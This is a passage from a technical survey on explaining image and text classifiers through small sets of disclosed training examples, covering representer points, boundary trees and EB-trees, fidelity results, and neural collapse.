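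The EB-tree for CIFAR-10 correctly classified almost 93% of test images using only 119 photographs, but it also relied on the original network's softmax outputs, whereas a new network had to learn everything from the 500 generated images. The comparison doesn't show how much of the EB-tree's accuracy came from the original network, because the networks differ and retraining may not be the best use of 500 images. Still, the size of the gap suggests that a few hundred images provide only a modest part of what a good classifier needs.

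### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived a sum over training points that requires neither a homogeneous network nor perfect training accuracy. It applies to the last layer only. Let fᵢ be the vector that reaches this layer for training point i, and let W be the layer's weight matrix, so that the class scores are Wfᵢ. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖W‖², which discourages large weights (adding such a penalty is called regularisation). At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero,

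(1/n) Σ gᵢfᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0,

where gᵢ is the derivative of point i's loss with respect to its class scores. Solving for W gives W = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = −gᵢ/(2λn). For a new input with vector f, the scores are therefore

Wf = Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·f).

Each term is a training point's representer value for that input. It combines a weight αᵢ from training with the similarity of the two vectors. A positive value raises a class's score and a negative value lowers it.

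The derivation needs both the penalty and training that continues until the gradient is zero. Without the penalty, λ is zero and W drops out of the equation. If training stops early and leaves a gradient r, the formula for W is off by r/(2λ). Yeh and colleagues used λ = 0.001 on CIFAR-10, which makes the error 500 times the leftover gradient, so they finish training the last layer with a more precise optimiser.

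With a softmax output and cross-entropy loss, −gᵢ is the target minus the softmax output. If a two-class network gives a training point's correct label a probability of 0.99, the entry of −gᵢ for that label is 0.01, while a probability of 0.55 gives an entry of 0.45. Points with uncertain predictions therefore get much larger weights than points with confident ones. This is somewhat like a support vector machine, except that no weight is exactly zero.

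A provider may have trained its network without such a penalty. In that case, Yeh and colleagues fit a new last layer with the penalty, using the original network's softmax outputs as targets. On CIFAR-10, the outputs computed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual ones, for both training and test images. But with these targets, αᵢ is proportional to the difference between the original network's softmax output and the new layer's. A large weight therefore marks a point where the two outputs differ most, and need not reflect the point's part in the original training.

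The near-perfect correlation also depends on keeping all 50,000 terms of the sum. Suppose the score for A minus the score for B consists of +3 and +2 from two training points and −0.01 from each of 600 others. The total is −1, so the label is B, but the two largest terms alone give +5 and the label A. Deleting points from a support vector machine is safe because the deleted points' terms are exactly zero, whereas the small terms here can add up. The largest terms also differ from one input to the next, so a provider who discloses one set for everyone would have to combine the lists from many inputs or rank the points by αᵢ alone.

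### Influence on training and closeness to the boundary

Ranking by αᵢ can favour points far from any boundary. In the earlier example, the point at 2 was mislabelled B in the training data, and the network did not learn the mistake. If the network gives B a probability of 0.05 at that point, the point's weight is proportional to 0.95. If it gives the correct label at 4 a probability of 0.6, that point's weight is proportional to only 0.4. The mislabelled point therefore ranks higher, although it is 2.6 units from the boundary and the point at 4 is only 0.6 units away.

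Yeh and colleagues used this tendency to find wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs and checked the points with the largest weights first. This found about as many wrong labels as ranking points by influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test input would change if one training point counted for more or less. Both methods found more wrong labels than checking points at random. The method is good for cleaning a dataset, but a provider who used it to show the boundary would be disclosing labelling errors.

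In another of their experiments, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. In all 12 cases, the same four training images were among the strongest negative influences on the antelope score. These images contained antelopes but were labelled as other animals, such as zebras or elephants. They help explain why the antelope score was too low, but an image labelled "elephant" can lower that score without being near the boundary between antelopes and deer.

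When labels are clean and the classes well separated, the two kinds of importance can coincide. On artificial two-dimensional data, the points with high representer values lay near the boundary, while the influence functions were zero everywhere. However, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer values depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the entire model. A training image from which the earlier layers learned to detect antlers may therefore get a small representer value, even though every later answer about deer depends on it.

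### Replacing the last layer

A provider can also change the model it deploys, so that its answers really do come from training examples. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a language model as usual and then replace its last layer with a simple classifier that works on the vectors from the layer before. They tried three such classifiers:

- The nearest-neighbour version takes the majority label among the five closest training examples.
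- The decision tree sends an input down a series of yes-or-no tests and takes the majority label of the training examples that ended up in the same place.
- L-means groups the training examples into as many clusters as there are labels and uses the majority label of the cluster whose centre is nearest.

One task, ToxiGen, was to separate toxic statements from benign ones. The other, e-SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives each original model's accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points after the replacement.

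| Task | Language model | Original | Nearest neighbours | Tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BART-large | 80.85 | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa-large | 82.77 | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5-large | 81.38 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI | BART-large | 90.28 | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa-large | 91.75 | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5-large | 90.85 | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

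None of the changes on ToxiGen was statistically significant. On e-SNLI, only three of the nine were, and all three were losses. The types of error can still change when accuracy barely does. With DeBERTa-large on ToxiGen, the tree lost only 0.22 points of accuracy, but the share of toxic statements it caught fell by almost 12 points, from about 74% to 62%. Its accuracy stayed similar because it also wrongly labelled fewer non-toxic statements as toxic.

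Su and colleagues also tested four larger models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On e-SNLI, Mistral was right 71.0% of the time when prompted for the answer, and 80.2% with the nearest-neighbour classifier. This comparison favours the classifier, which had labelled examples to learn from. The vectors also first went through a logistic regression trained on the task. The simple classifiers could do much worse without that step, so much of the sorting happened in the regression, before any distances were measured.

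Su and colleagues stress that they replace the original network rather than approximate it. The replacement produces the answers users receive, so there is no fidelity gap to measure. A gap can return if the provider shows fewer examples than the classifier used. In one case, the nearest-neighbour version classified a harmful statement about public services as benign, although the closest training example was labelled "harmful", because the other neighbours outvoted it. Even the full list of neighbours does not explain why the network placed those examples close to the input.

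The greater difficulty for a provider who can release only a few points is the amount of data these methods rely on. L-means reduces the training set to two or three cluster centres, but each centre is an average, and on ToxiGen the provider would have to release thousands of statements to show what it is based on. The nearest-neighbour version uses only five examples per answer, but it draws them from the whole training set, which for e-SNLI contains 549,361 sentence pairs. Removing those five may not change the answer, because other examples with the same label are often only slightly farther away. Su and colleagues looked for sets of training examples whose removal would change a given answer, and for the nearest-neighbour version on ToxiGen, the median set contained 211 examples.

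They suggest that a classifier could use a smaller subset both to predict and to explain, with some loss of accuracy. An EB-tree could do this. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, deploying the tree would have lowered accuracy only slightly, though it would still have needed the network to measure the distances.

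## Arranging the points in a tree that crosses the boundaries

Wu and colleagues arrange their disclosed points in a tree, so that classifying an input also produces a short sequence of comparisons to show the user. The design builds on the boundary tree of Mathy and colleagues.

### How a boundary tree grows

A boundary tree stores one training example at each node. The search for an input's label starts at the root and compares the input's distance to the root with its distance to each of the root's children. If the root is closest, the search stops there. Otherwise it moves to the closest child and repeats the comparison with that child and its own children. The input gets the label of the node where the search stops. Mathy and colleagues call this node "locally closest" because none of its children is closer to the input.

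Training uses the same search to find the locally closest node to each new example. If the two have the same label, the algorithm discards the example; otherwise, it attaches the example to that node as a new child. Every edge therefore joins two examples with different labels. With only two classes, the labels alternate from one level to the next, so a node's depth determines its label.

Suppose five examples in the plane arrive in the order shown here.

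| New example | Distances measured | Search stops at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), label A | none | – | root |
| (4, 0), label B | 4.0 to (0, 0) | (0, 0), label A | child of (0, 0) |
| (0, 4), label B | 4.0 to (0, 0), 5.7 to (4, 0) | (0, 0), label A | child of (0, 0) |
| (5, 4), label A | 6.4 to (0, 0), 4.1 to (4, 0), 5.0 to (0, 4) | (4, 0), label B | child of (4, 0) |
| (4, 5), label A | 6.4 to (0, 0), 5.0 to (4, 0), 4.1 to (0, 4) | (0, 4), label B | child of (0, 4) |

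The search misses the closest stored point to the last example, (4, 5). That point is (5, 4), which is 1.4 away and has the same label. But (5, 4) is below (4, 0) in the tree, and the search had already moved to (0, 4), so it never measured that distance. Hart's rule compares each example with every stored point and would have skipped (4, 5). The tree stores it, so a provider who publishes the tree discloses one more point than necessary.

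This search is called greedy because it takes the best step available and never goes back. It saves time in a large tree, but with about a hundred nodes one could easily measure the distance to every node. That would not always give better answers, because the algorithm adds points to correct the mistakes of its own search, and the same points can do worse with a different one. If (4, 5) had been a B, the greedy search would have stopped at (0, 4), found a matching label and discarded the example. A full search over the four stored points would then find (5, 4) and wrongly return A.

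Adding a node can also make the tree mislabel an example it had labelled correctly. Kersjes (2018), in *Differentiable Boundary Trees*, explains that the tree always gives the right label for an example it has just processed, because either the label already matched and the tree stayed the same, or the example is now a node at distance zero from itself. This guarantee lasts only until the algorithm inserts another node. In the earlier line example, a boundary tree built in ascending order stores only 0 and 5 and mislabels the point at 4, as Hart's rule does after its first pass. Hart's rule corrects this in a second pass, but a boundary tree makes only one. Its nodes are therefore not necessarily a consistent subset, though Mathy and colleagues found training errors below 1% after one pass on all six of their data sets.

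A boundary forest combines trees with different roots, 50 in these experiments, to improve accuracy. Each tree returns its locally closest node, and closer nodes count for more in the vote. On MNIST, with distances between raw pixel values, the forest had an error rate of 2.24%, compared with 3.08% for the nearest-neighbour rule over all 60,000 training images. It classified the test images in 24 seconds, while the full rule took about 2,900 seconds. On a set of seismic data, however, the forest was less accurate, with an error rate of 40.6% against 34.6% for the full rule. A provider using a forest would have to disclose every example in any of its trees, so a single tree is more attractive when the aim is to release few points.

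### From boundary tree to EB-tree

An edge between two points with different labels must cross a boundary, but the edge can be long and its ends far from the boundary. Wu and colleagues name this as one of three weaknesses of the basic tree, along with its size and limited fidelity. The EB-tree addresses all three by changing the order in which points enter the tree, but keeps the greedy search and the rule for adding nodes.

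The tree uses distances between softmax outputs. Zoran, Lakshminarayanan and Blundell (2017), in *Learning Deep Nearest Neighbor Representations Using Differentiable Boundary Trees*, had pointed out that trees are efficient when the representation separates the classes and gives them simple boundaries, and they trained a network to produce such a representation. Wu and colleagues thought that method required too much computation for large data sets, so they used the output of the network they wanted to explain, which already separates the classes according to that network's own labels.

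The construction then has six steps:

1. Pass every training point through the network and record its softmax output and the network's label.
2. Sort the points, nearest first, by their distance from the fitted surface that separates their own class from the others.
3. Make the first point the root and treat it as the current node.
4. Find the 32 nearest neighbours of the current node. Choose one whose label is the current node's "second closest class". If there is none, take the next point from the sorted list.
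5. Search the tree for the node locally closest to the chosen point. If the labels differ, attach the point there and make it the current node. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no points remain.

Once the tree is finished, the softmax output of a user's new image goes down the tree, and the user sees the path of training images along with the answer.

Step 2 relies on Wu and colleagues' assumption that the classes are linearly separable, which means that a flat surface can put all of one class on one side and everything else on the other. This is true if every softmax output has an entry above one half, because the surface where a class's entry equals one half then separates that class from the rest. Otherwise it can fail. For example, a three-class network might produce the outputs (0.45, 0.55, 0), (0.45, 0, 0.55) and (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), which belong to classes 2, 3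 and 1 respectively. The third output lies exactly halfway between the other two, so no flat surface can put it on one side and both of them on the other.

The network is unsure about images whose outputs have no entry above one half. A point close to the boundary between two classes has two nearly equal entries, and even a small score for a third class pushes both below one half. The assumption is therefore least likely to hold for the points that matter most to the order. Support vector machine software usually allows some points on the wrong side, so the resulting order may still be good enough. The provider could also avoid the problem by sorting on the difference between the two largest entries.

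### What stitching adds

The neighbour search in step 4 is called boundary stitching. Without it, the algorithm would process the points in ascending order of distance from the boundary and could discard a point before the tree contained anything that showed the point was needed.

Suppose the boundary is the vertical line x = 0 in a plane, with As on the left and Bs on the right. There are As at (−1, 0) and (−2, 8) and a B at (3, 5), at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the boundary. If the algorithm takes the points in ascending order of distance, (−1, 0) becomes the root. The algorithm discards (−2, 8) because it has the same label as the only node, then attaches (3, 5). But (−2, 8) is 8.1 from the stored A and 5.8 from the stored B, so the finished tree wrongly labels it B.

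With stitching, the algorithm looks for a neighbour of the root from the other class and attaches (3, 5) second. For (−2, 8), the search moves from the root to (3, 5). The labels of these two points differ, so the algorithm attaches (−2, 8) to (3, 5). The tree now has three nodes and labels all three points correctly.

Stitching also tends to shorten the edges. Two points equally close to the boundary can lie at opposite ends of it, and may then have little in common for a user to compare. Choosing the next point from the current node's neighbours makes the two points joined by an edge more likely to resemble each other. This isn't guaranteed, because step 5 attaches the chosen point wherever the search stops, which may not be at the current node.

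Finding neighbours among tens of thousands of points can be slow, so Wu and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing. It sorts points into buckets so that nearby points are more likely to land in the same one, then searches only the matching buckets. It can miss some true neighbours. Exact search might have been practical for a tree as small as theirs, since searching 60,000 points once for each of 102 nodes requires calculating about 6 million distances between vectors of ten numbers. Hashing matters more if the algorithm searches again for every candidate, as the published pseudocode does.

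### Gaps in the published pseudocode

The typeset paper and Wu and colleagues' HTML version print the same incomplete pseudocode. The most serious gap is that no instruction removes a point from the sorted list when the neighbour search returns that point, even though the main loop ends when the list is empty.

In the example with three points, this makes the program run forever. It attaches (3, 5) and then (−2, 8), which becomes the current node. The neighbour search then looks for a B near (−2, 8) and returns (3, 5), which is already in the tree. The search for a parent ends at (3, 5) itself, the labels match, and nothing changes, so the next round repeats the same steps. A working program must remove each point after processing it, and the paper's text suggests this by saying that construction continues until all points are processed.

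Other details are also missing:

- The neighbour search looks up the current node's position in the sorted list, although the program has already removed the root from that list.
- It uses this position and two undefined quantities, N and n, to choose a hash table. The formula would make sense if N were the number of training points and n the number of tables, each covering one stretch of the sorted list.
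- The pseudocode doesn't define the "second closest class". The class with the second-largest softmax entry is a natural choice, but the class whose fitted surface is second closest would also match the name.
- The branch for a point with a matching label is empty. The text says that the algorithm discards the point, but not whether it should then try the same node's other neighbours or return to the sorted list.

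These choices change the order in which points enter the tree, and a boundary tree depends on that order. Someone could therefore implement the description correctly and still get a tree of a different size, with different images in it.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Wu and colleagues tested the method on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and on a recurrent convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Their basic boundary trees processed the training points in random order, so the results for these trees are averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

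| Data | Classifier | Error rate | Fidelity | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 0.56% | 100% | – |
| MNIST | Basic boundary tree | 1.02% (0.14) | 99.39% (0.11) | 263 (39) |
| MNIST | EB-tree | 0.59% | 99.72% | 102 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network | 7.10% | 100% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic boundary tree | 8.54% (0.31) | 98.89% (0.19) | 392 (42) |
| CIFAR-10 | EB-tree | 7.23% | 99.56% | 119 |

The EB-trees contain 0.17% of the 60,000 MNIST training images and 0.24% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

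The fidelity figures are F-measures. For a single class, such as 7, precision (P) is the share of the tree's 7s that the network also labels 7, and recall (R) is the share of the network's 7s that the tree also labels 7. The F-measure is 2PR/(P + R). Wu and colleagues do not say how they combined the ten classes. If they pooled all the decisions, the result equals the share of matching labels. If they averaged ten separate F-measures, it could differ, though probably not by much, because both test sets have classes of similar size.

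If the figures are plain shares of the test images, the EB-tree disagreed with the network on about 28 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and the basic tree on about 61. On CIFAR-10, the numbers are about 44 and 111. The improvements are roughly three times the standard deviation of the basic trees' results, so a lucky order is unlikely to explain them, but they come from only one network for each data set.

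The basic trees also help answer the main question of how much of the fidelity comes from the disclosed points. Their distances almost certainly came from the network too, because a single basic tree with about 263 images had an error rate of 1.02% on MNIST, while the forest of Mathy and colleagues made more than twice as many errors with 50 trees and pixel distances. If so, a tree built in random order already reached 99.39% fidelity on MNIST and 98.89% on CIFAR-10 when it could use softmax outputs. Sorting and stitching added 0.33 and 0.67 percentage points, respectively. Their larger contribution was to cut the number of disclosed images by more than half.

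This leaves open how few points would be enough. Wu and colleagues do not report the fidelity of a very small random set under the same distances. That comparison would show whether the tree needed these particular images or whether softmax outputs make high fidelity easy to reach with almost any images.

### Finding mislabelled digits

A provider can also use the tree to check its own data. Wu and colleagues define "boundary projection", which collects all the edges between two chosen classes and displays their images in two rows, one for each class. A mislabelled image often looks like the class on the other side of the boundary, so it may stand out in its row.

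In the rows for 3 and 5 on MNIST, one image labelled 3 and another labelled 5 both looked like 9s. A third image's label was also hard to explain. Wu and colleagues checked all three and confirmed that they were mislabelled.

The paper doesn't report how many of the labelling errors in MNIST the tree missed, but there is reason to expect it to miss some, because it is built using the network's labels. If the network has learned a wrong label, the image appears in the tree under that label and looks out of place. But if the network predicts the correct label despite the error, as it did for the mislabelled point at 2 in the earlier example on a line, the image appears under the correct label and looks ordinary. It may also lie far from any boundary, in which case the algorithm would probably discard it. Comparing the training labels directly with the network's predictions would find these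 cases, so that check complements the tree.

A provider should probably run such a check before publishing the tree, because labelling errors that the network has learned could otherwise take up part of a very small disclosed set.

### Detecting an unseen class

The second use concerns inputs from a class absent from the training data. Wu and colleagues built a 52-node EB-tree for the network in their earlier example, a LeNet-5 trained only on the digits 0 to 8. They simulated a stream of new images that included 9s.

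To detect such inputs, they compare a new image with the training images that followed the same path through the tree and stopped at the same node. They turn each image's position relative to that node, its parent and its children into a probability distribution, and measure how much these distributions differ. This gives every image a strangeness score α. The p-value of a new image z at a node reached by the set of training images D is

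p = (number of images in D with a score of at least α_z) / (number of images in D).

A low p-value means few training images at that node are at least as unusual as the new one. One of the 9s, which the network called a 4, had a p-value of 0.0069, so fewer than 7 in 1,000 of the training images it was compared with were at least as unusual. With a threshold of 0.01, the method caught 991 of 1,000 nines.

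An existing method by Jordaney and colleagues caught 99.2%, but it compared each input with many more training images. The tree reduced the computation by about 97.1%. This is plausible because the tree divides the training data among 52 nodes, and an even split would give each node about 2% of the data.

The 99.1% covers only the 9s, so it does not measure how often the method raises a false alarm about a digit from 0 to 8. With a threshold of 0.01, the method should flag about 1% of familiar inputs if they resemble the comparison images, or about 90 false alarms among 9,000 familiar digits. The real rate could be higher, because a network tends to be more certain about images it has trained on than about new ones, so new images may look stranger than they should.

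The test also needs more data than the provider has disclosed. A user with the 52 images in the tree can follow an input to its final node, but doesn't have the thousands of other training images that reached that node. The provider could run the test for users and return the p-value with each answer, or it could publish the strangeness scores for each node without the images. Either way, the user would have to trust the provider's calculation.

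### Pairs and graphs

The 2018 Web Conference paper presents the same basic method. According to the 2017 abstract, users gain a better understanding by traversing the points in the tree, but in the 2018 abstract, Wu and colleagues attribute this understanding to pairs of data points. A pair is easier to interpret than a path because it doesn't depend on the order in which the search reached the nodes, and a provider could publish a list of pairs without the tree.

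Wu, Nock and colleagues replace the tree with a boundary graph in *SMINT*. In a tree, each node except the root has exactly one parent, so two neighbouring points can end up in different branches with no link between them, as (4, 5) and (5, 4) did in the traced example. A link from (0, 4) to (5, 4) would have let the search for (4, 5) continue to its true nearest point.

With enough links, a greedy search always finds the point nearest the input. Suppose a graph links every two points whose Voronoi cells share a wall, and the search is at a point v that is not the nearest. The straight line from v to the input must leave v's cell through a wall. The input lies on the far side of that wall, so it is closer to the point in the next cell than to v, and the search can move there. Each move brings the search closer to the input, and it can stop only at the nearest point. Such a graph needs links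 between points with the same label as well as links across the boundary, and in many dimensions it can have a very large number of them.

The abstract claims fidelity above 99% on both MNIST and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, after disclosing "only a tiny fraction" of the training data. The graph also includes saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the answer, and masks that cover parts of the input. A separate test uses the network's hidden layers to estimate how reliable each interpretation is. The abstract also claims that in a pilot study with people, the system was easier to interpret than existing methods.

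The ImageNet claim would extend the approach well beyond ten classes, but a tiny fraction of ImageNet could still be many images. A nearest-neighbour rule can only return labels that appear in its disclosed set, and the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Covering them all takes at least 1,000 photographs, which is about ten times as many as either EB-tree contains but less than 0.1% of the roughly 1.3 million training images.

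## Choosing the space in which distance is measured

A nearest-neighbour rule needs at least one disclosed point per class. If it measures distances between softmax outputs, one point per class is also nearly enough to reproduce all of the network's answers, and the provider's choice of images hardly matters.

### One confident example per class

Suppose a network gives an input the softmax output p = (p₁, …, pₖ). The most confident output imaginable for class i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. With three classes, the possible outputs form a triangle and these vectors are its corners, so eᵢ can be called the corner of class i. The squared distance from p to this corner is

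|p − eᵢ|² = |p|² − 2pᵢ + 1.

Only the middle term differs from class to class, so the nearest corner belongs to the class with the largest entry, which is the label the network assigns. If a provider discloses one example at each corner, the nearest-neighbour rule over those examples has 100% fidelity.

For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), |p|² is 0.38, and the squared distances to the three corners are 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98. Ordering the classes from nearest corner to farthest gives the same ranking as ordering them from highest score to lowest.

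Softmax entries are always positive, so no example lies exactly at a corner, but one classified with high confidence is close enough. Suppose every disclosed example has a score of 0.999 for its own class. Each then lies within about 0.0014 of its corner, so using it instead of the corner changes any distance by at most that much. If pᵢ > pⱼ, the distances from p to corners i and j differ by at least (pᵢ − pⱼ)/√2. The rule can therefore assign p to class j instead of i only if the two scores are within 0.004 of each other.

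For MNIST or CIFAR-10, such a set has ten images, while the EB-trees have 102 and 119. The argument also doesn't depend on what the images show, because in this space the network sorts the inputs and the disclosed points only label the resulting groups. A provider could replace a clear 7 with a smudge that the network classifies as a 7 with high confidence, and almost no answer would change.

This is derived from the definition of distance, not from an experiment, and Wu and colleagues do not report a test with one confident image per class. Two papers make similar points, though not about the EB-tree. Adikari and Draper (2018), in *Efficient learning of neighbor representations for boundary trees and forests*, observe that a learned representation discards much of the information unrelated to the labels, so a few stored points are often enough. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations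 of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe adding layers that turn a network's answer into a corner vector, so that the resulting representation contains only the answer. They use this to show that a reasonable learning method could, in principle, map even new inputs to just one point per class.

### Why boundary points can do worse

With two classes, the second score is one minus the first, so the first score alone determines the position of an output. The network switches classes at 0.5. Suppose the provider discloses two points near the boundary, with first-class scores of 0.55 and 0.48. The surrogate switches halfway between them, at 0.515. The network assigns an input with a score of 0.51 to the first class, but the surrogate mislabels it because it is 0.03 from the second-class point and 0.04 from the first-class point. If the disclosed points were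 instead confident ones, at 0.999 and 0.002, the surrogate would switch at 0.5005 and label the input correctly.

In the earlier example of six points on a line, close pairs were safer because the network's boundary could be anywhere between the two points. Here the boundary is always where the top two scores are equal, so its position is known in advance. Confident outputs gather near the corners, at almost equal distances from the boundary, so a wide pair is well balanced without any effort by the provider.

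The loss of fidelity is normally small, because a well-trained network gives few inputs a score between 0.5 and 0.515. Some of the EB-trees' few disagreements with their networks may come from inputs with scores this close to 0.5, and others from the greedy search. Ten images that the network classifies confidently would probably have produced fewer disagreements. A provider who prefers boundary points therefore needs a reason other than fidelity, such as what people can learn by looking at them.

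### The same tree in three spaces

The size of a boundary tree also depends heavily on the space in which distance is measured. In *Learning Deep Nearest Neighbor Representations Using Differentiable Boundary Trees*, Zoran and colleagues built single trees from all 60,000 MNIST training images, using three kinds of distance.

| Classifier | Test error | Stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary tree, raw pixels | 11.01% | 8,536 |
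| Boundary tree, representation from a network trained to classify | 5.5% | 2,906 |
| Boundary tree, representation trained for the tree | 1.85% | 202 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule, raw pixels | 5.0% | 60,000 |
| Network used directly as a classifier | 2.4% | – |

The first three rows use the same tree-building rule and the same images. Changing the distance cut the number of stored images by a factor of 42 and the error by a factor of about six. The baselines may be weak, though. Mathy and colleagues reported an error of 3.08% for the nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels, compared with 5.0% in this table.

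The argument about corners applies only to softmax outputs, so it does not conflict with the second row, where the tree made more than twice as many errors as the network. The layer just before the softmax can behave quite differently. Suppose a three-class network gives an input the raw scores (8, 0, 0), and so labels it A. The provider has disclosed an A with scores (20, 0, 0) and a B with scores (0, 1, 0). The input is 12 away from the A and about 8.1 from the B, so the nearest-neighbour rule labels it B. After the softmax, the input is less than 0.001 from the A and about 1 from the B, so the rule labels it A. The softmax moves outputs that differ only in confidence closer together, which removes most of the opportunities for the rule to give a different label from the network.

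### Training a representation for the tree

The 202-image tree used a network that Zoran and colleagues had trained to make boundary trees work well. The network turns each image's 784 pixel values into 20 numbers, and the tree uses these numbers to measure the distance between images.

Gradient-based training doesn't work with an ordinary tree search, because the search makes all-or-nothing choices and a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every choice the same. Zoran and colleagues therefore treat each step of the search as random. The chance of moving to a candidate node is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the node's distance from the input. With candidates at distances 1, 2 and 3, the chances are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At the last step, each label's score is the sum of the chances of the candidates with that label. These scores change smoothly with the weights, so training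 can raise the right label's score by bringing the input closer to nodes with that label.

The tree depends on the network, which keeps changing, so the procedure alternates between the two:

1. Build a tree from 1,000 images, using the network as it is.
2. Keep the tree fixed and adjust the network 1,000 times, each time with one new image.
3. Discard the tree and start again.

The early trees are large because the network still separates the digits badly. By the end, a tree built from 1,000 images keeps only about 25 of them and makes errors on less than 2% of the test set. Some digits, such as 4, need only one example.

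In the clearest example, an artificial data set called half-moons, the curve of the boundary came entirely from the network. The data set has two classes in a plane, each lying along an arc. After training on 1,000 points, the network had moved the arcs into two separate clusters, and a tree with two nodes classified all the training and test points correctly. Two stored points can produce only a straight boundary in the original plane, so someone who saw only those points could not have drawn the curved one.

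### Dropping the tree

Adikari and Draper noticed that only the candidates at the last step of the tree affect this training. The chance of reaching that step multiplies every label's score by the same amount, so it cancels when the scores are rescaled to sum to one.

They replaced the tree with what they call a boundary set, which their algorithm builds in essentially a single pass of Hart's rule. During training, all the stored examples contribute to the prediction, and closer ones count for more. Using them all also suits graphics processors, because every input requires the same calculation.

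They tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures with the same image size and number of classes. They also ran two versions of the earlier method. The first follows their understanding of the original and treats the stored images' vectors as fixed when it adjusts the weights, while the second accounts for changes in those vectors. In each case the stored images are the nodes of a final tree built from all 60,000 training images.

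| Method | MNIST error | Stored | Fashion-MNIST error | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.48% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Tree training, stored vectors fixed | 2.23% | 220 | 14.2% | 505 |
| Tree training, stored vectors adjusted | 1.71% | 46 | 10.9% | 31 |
| Boundary-set training | 1.52% | 29 | 10.3% | 26 |

The ordinary network was more accurate than every tree, although the best tree had beaten the network in the 2017 experiment. That earlier result was probably due more to a weak comparison network than to the strength of the trees. The number of stored images fell again, and by more, to 29 for ten classes.

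The best tree for clothing is slightly smaller than the best tree for digits, even though clothing is harder to classify. The number of stored images depends on how compactly the network groups its inputs, and a harder task does not necessarily make those groups less compact. A small disclosed set is therefore poor evidence that a network's boundary is simple in the space of images.

These methods train the network and the stored set together, so a provider with a finished network would have to replace it to use them. But Zoran and colleagues also tried an existing CIFAR-10 network, taking vectors from the layer before the softmax. A tree built from 100 training photographs kept 22 of them and had an error rate of 13.06%, against 9% for the network. Given these error rates, the two must have agreed on at least 77.9% of the test photographs, and probably agreed on many more. Careful selection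 cannot explain much of that result, because the other 49,900 training photographs were never searched for better examples.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can bring a network's last hidden layer close to the same condition without anyone aiming for it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks whose training continued long after they had learned to label almost every training image correctly. They named the resulting pattern neural collapse, and it has four parts:

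- The last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards their average, the class mean.
- Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as wide as possible. The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's label becomes that of the nearest class mean.

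The last part follows from the two before it. Let h be an input's vector and mᵢ the mean of class i, both measured from the overall mean. If the weights line up with the means, the score for class i is a positive multiple of mᵢ·h, plus a constant that is the same for every class. The squared distance is

|h − mᵢ|² = |h|² − 2mᵢ·h + |mᵢ|².

All the mᵢ have the same length, so only the middle term varies, and the nearest mean has the highest score. The algebra is the same as for the softmax corners. Once a class has collapsed, any of its training images lies close to the class mean and can be used in its place.

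Papyan and colleagues tested three standard network designs on seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They plotted how often each network's answers on test images differed from those of the nearest-class-mean rule. This share fell towards zero as training went on. It equals one minus the fidelity of a surrogate with one stored point per class.

Later work narrows the claim. Hui and colleagues trained several designs on five image collections and found that vectors of training images gathered around their class means, while those of test images stayed much more spread out. They doubt that full collapse on new images is possible, since a network trained on ten examples would then have to sort every new input into the best possible class. This is consistent with the falling disagreement on test images, because the derivation puts no condition on h. A new image can land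 far from every class mean and still be nearest to the one the network chooses. The spread matters more if the provider uses real images in place of exact means, because the substitution shifts the boundary slightly and the spread leaves more inputs near it.

The choice of layer matters too. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, repeated the comparison at several depths and found less disagreement in deeper layers, for both training and test data. A provider can run the same check on its own network. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) defines a matching rate between the network and the nearest-class-mean rule for any layer and any set of inputs, so the provider could compute it on data like the users' own. Results on familiar data may not carry over. According to Cohen, Giryes and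 Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, networks classify new data much as a nearest-neighbour rule on their layers would only if they have not overfitted, that is, learned the training data at the expense of new cases.

### When collapse fails to appear

Recent studies have found that collapse also depends on details of training that a user would rarely know. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 3,900 training runs with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. They compared Adam with AdamW. The two differ only in how they apply weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. Adam adds this pull to the gradient and then rescales the sum, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. Networks trained with Adam or with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) collapsed,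 but those trained with AdamW did not.

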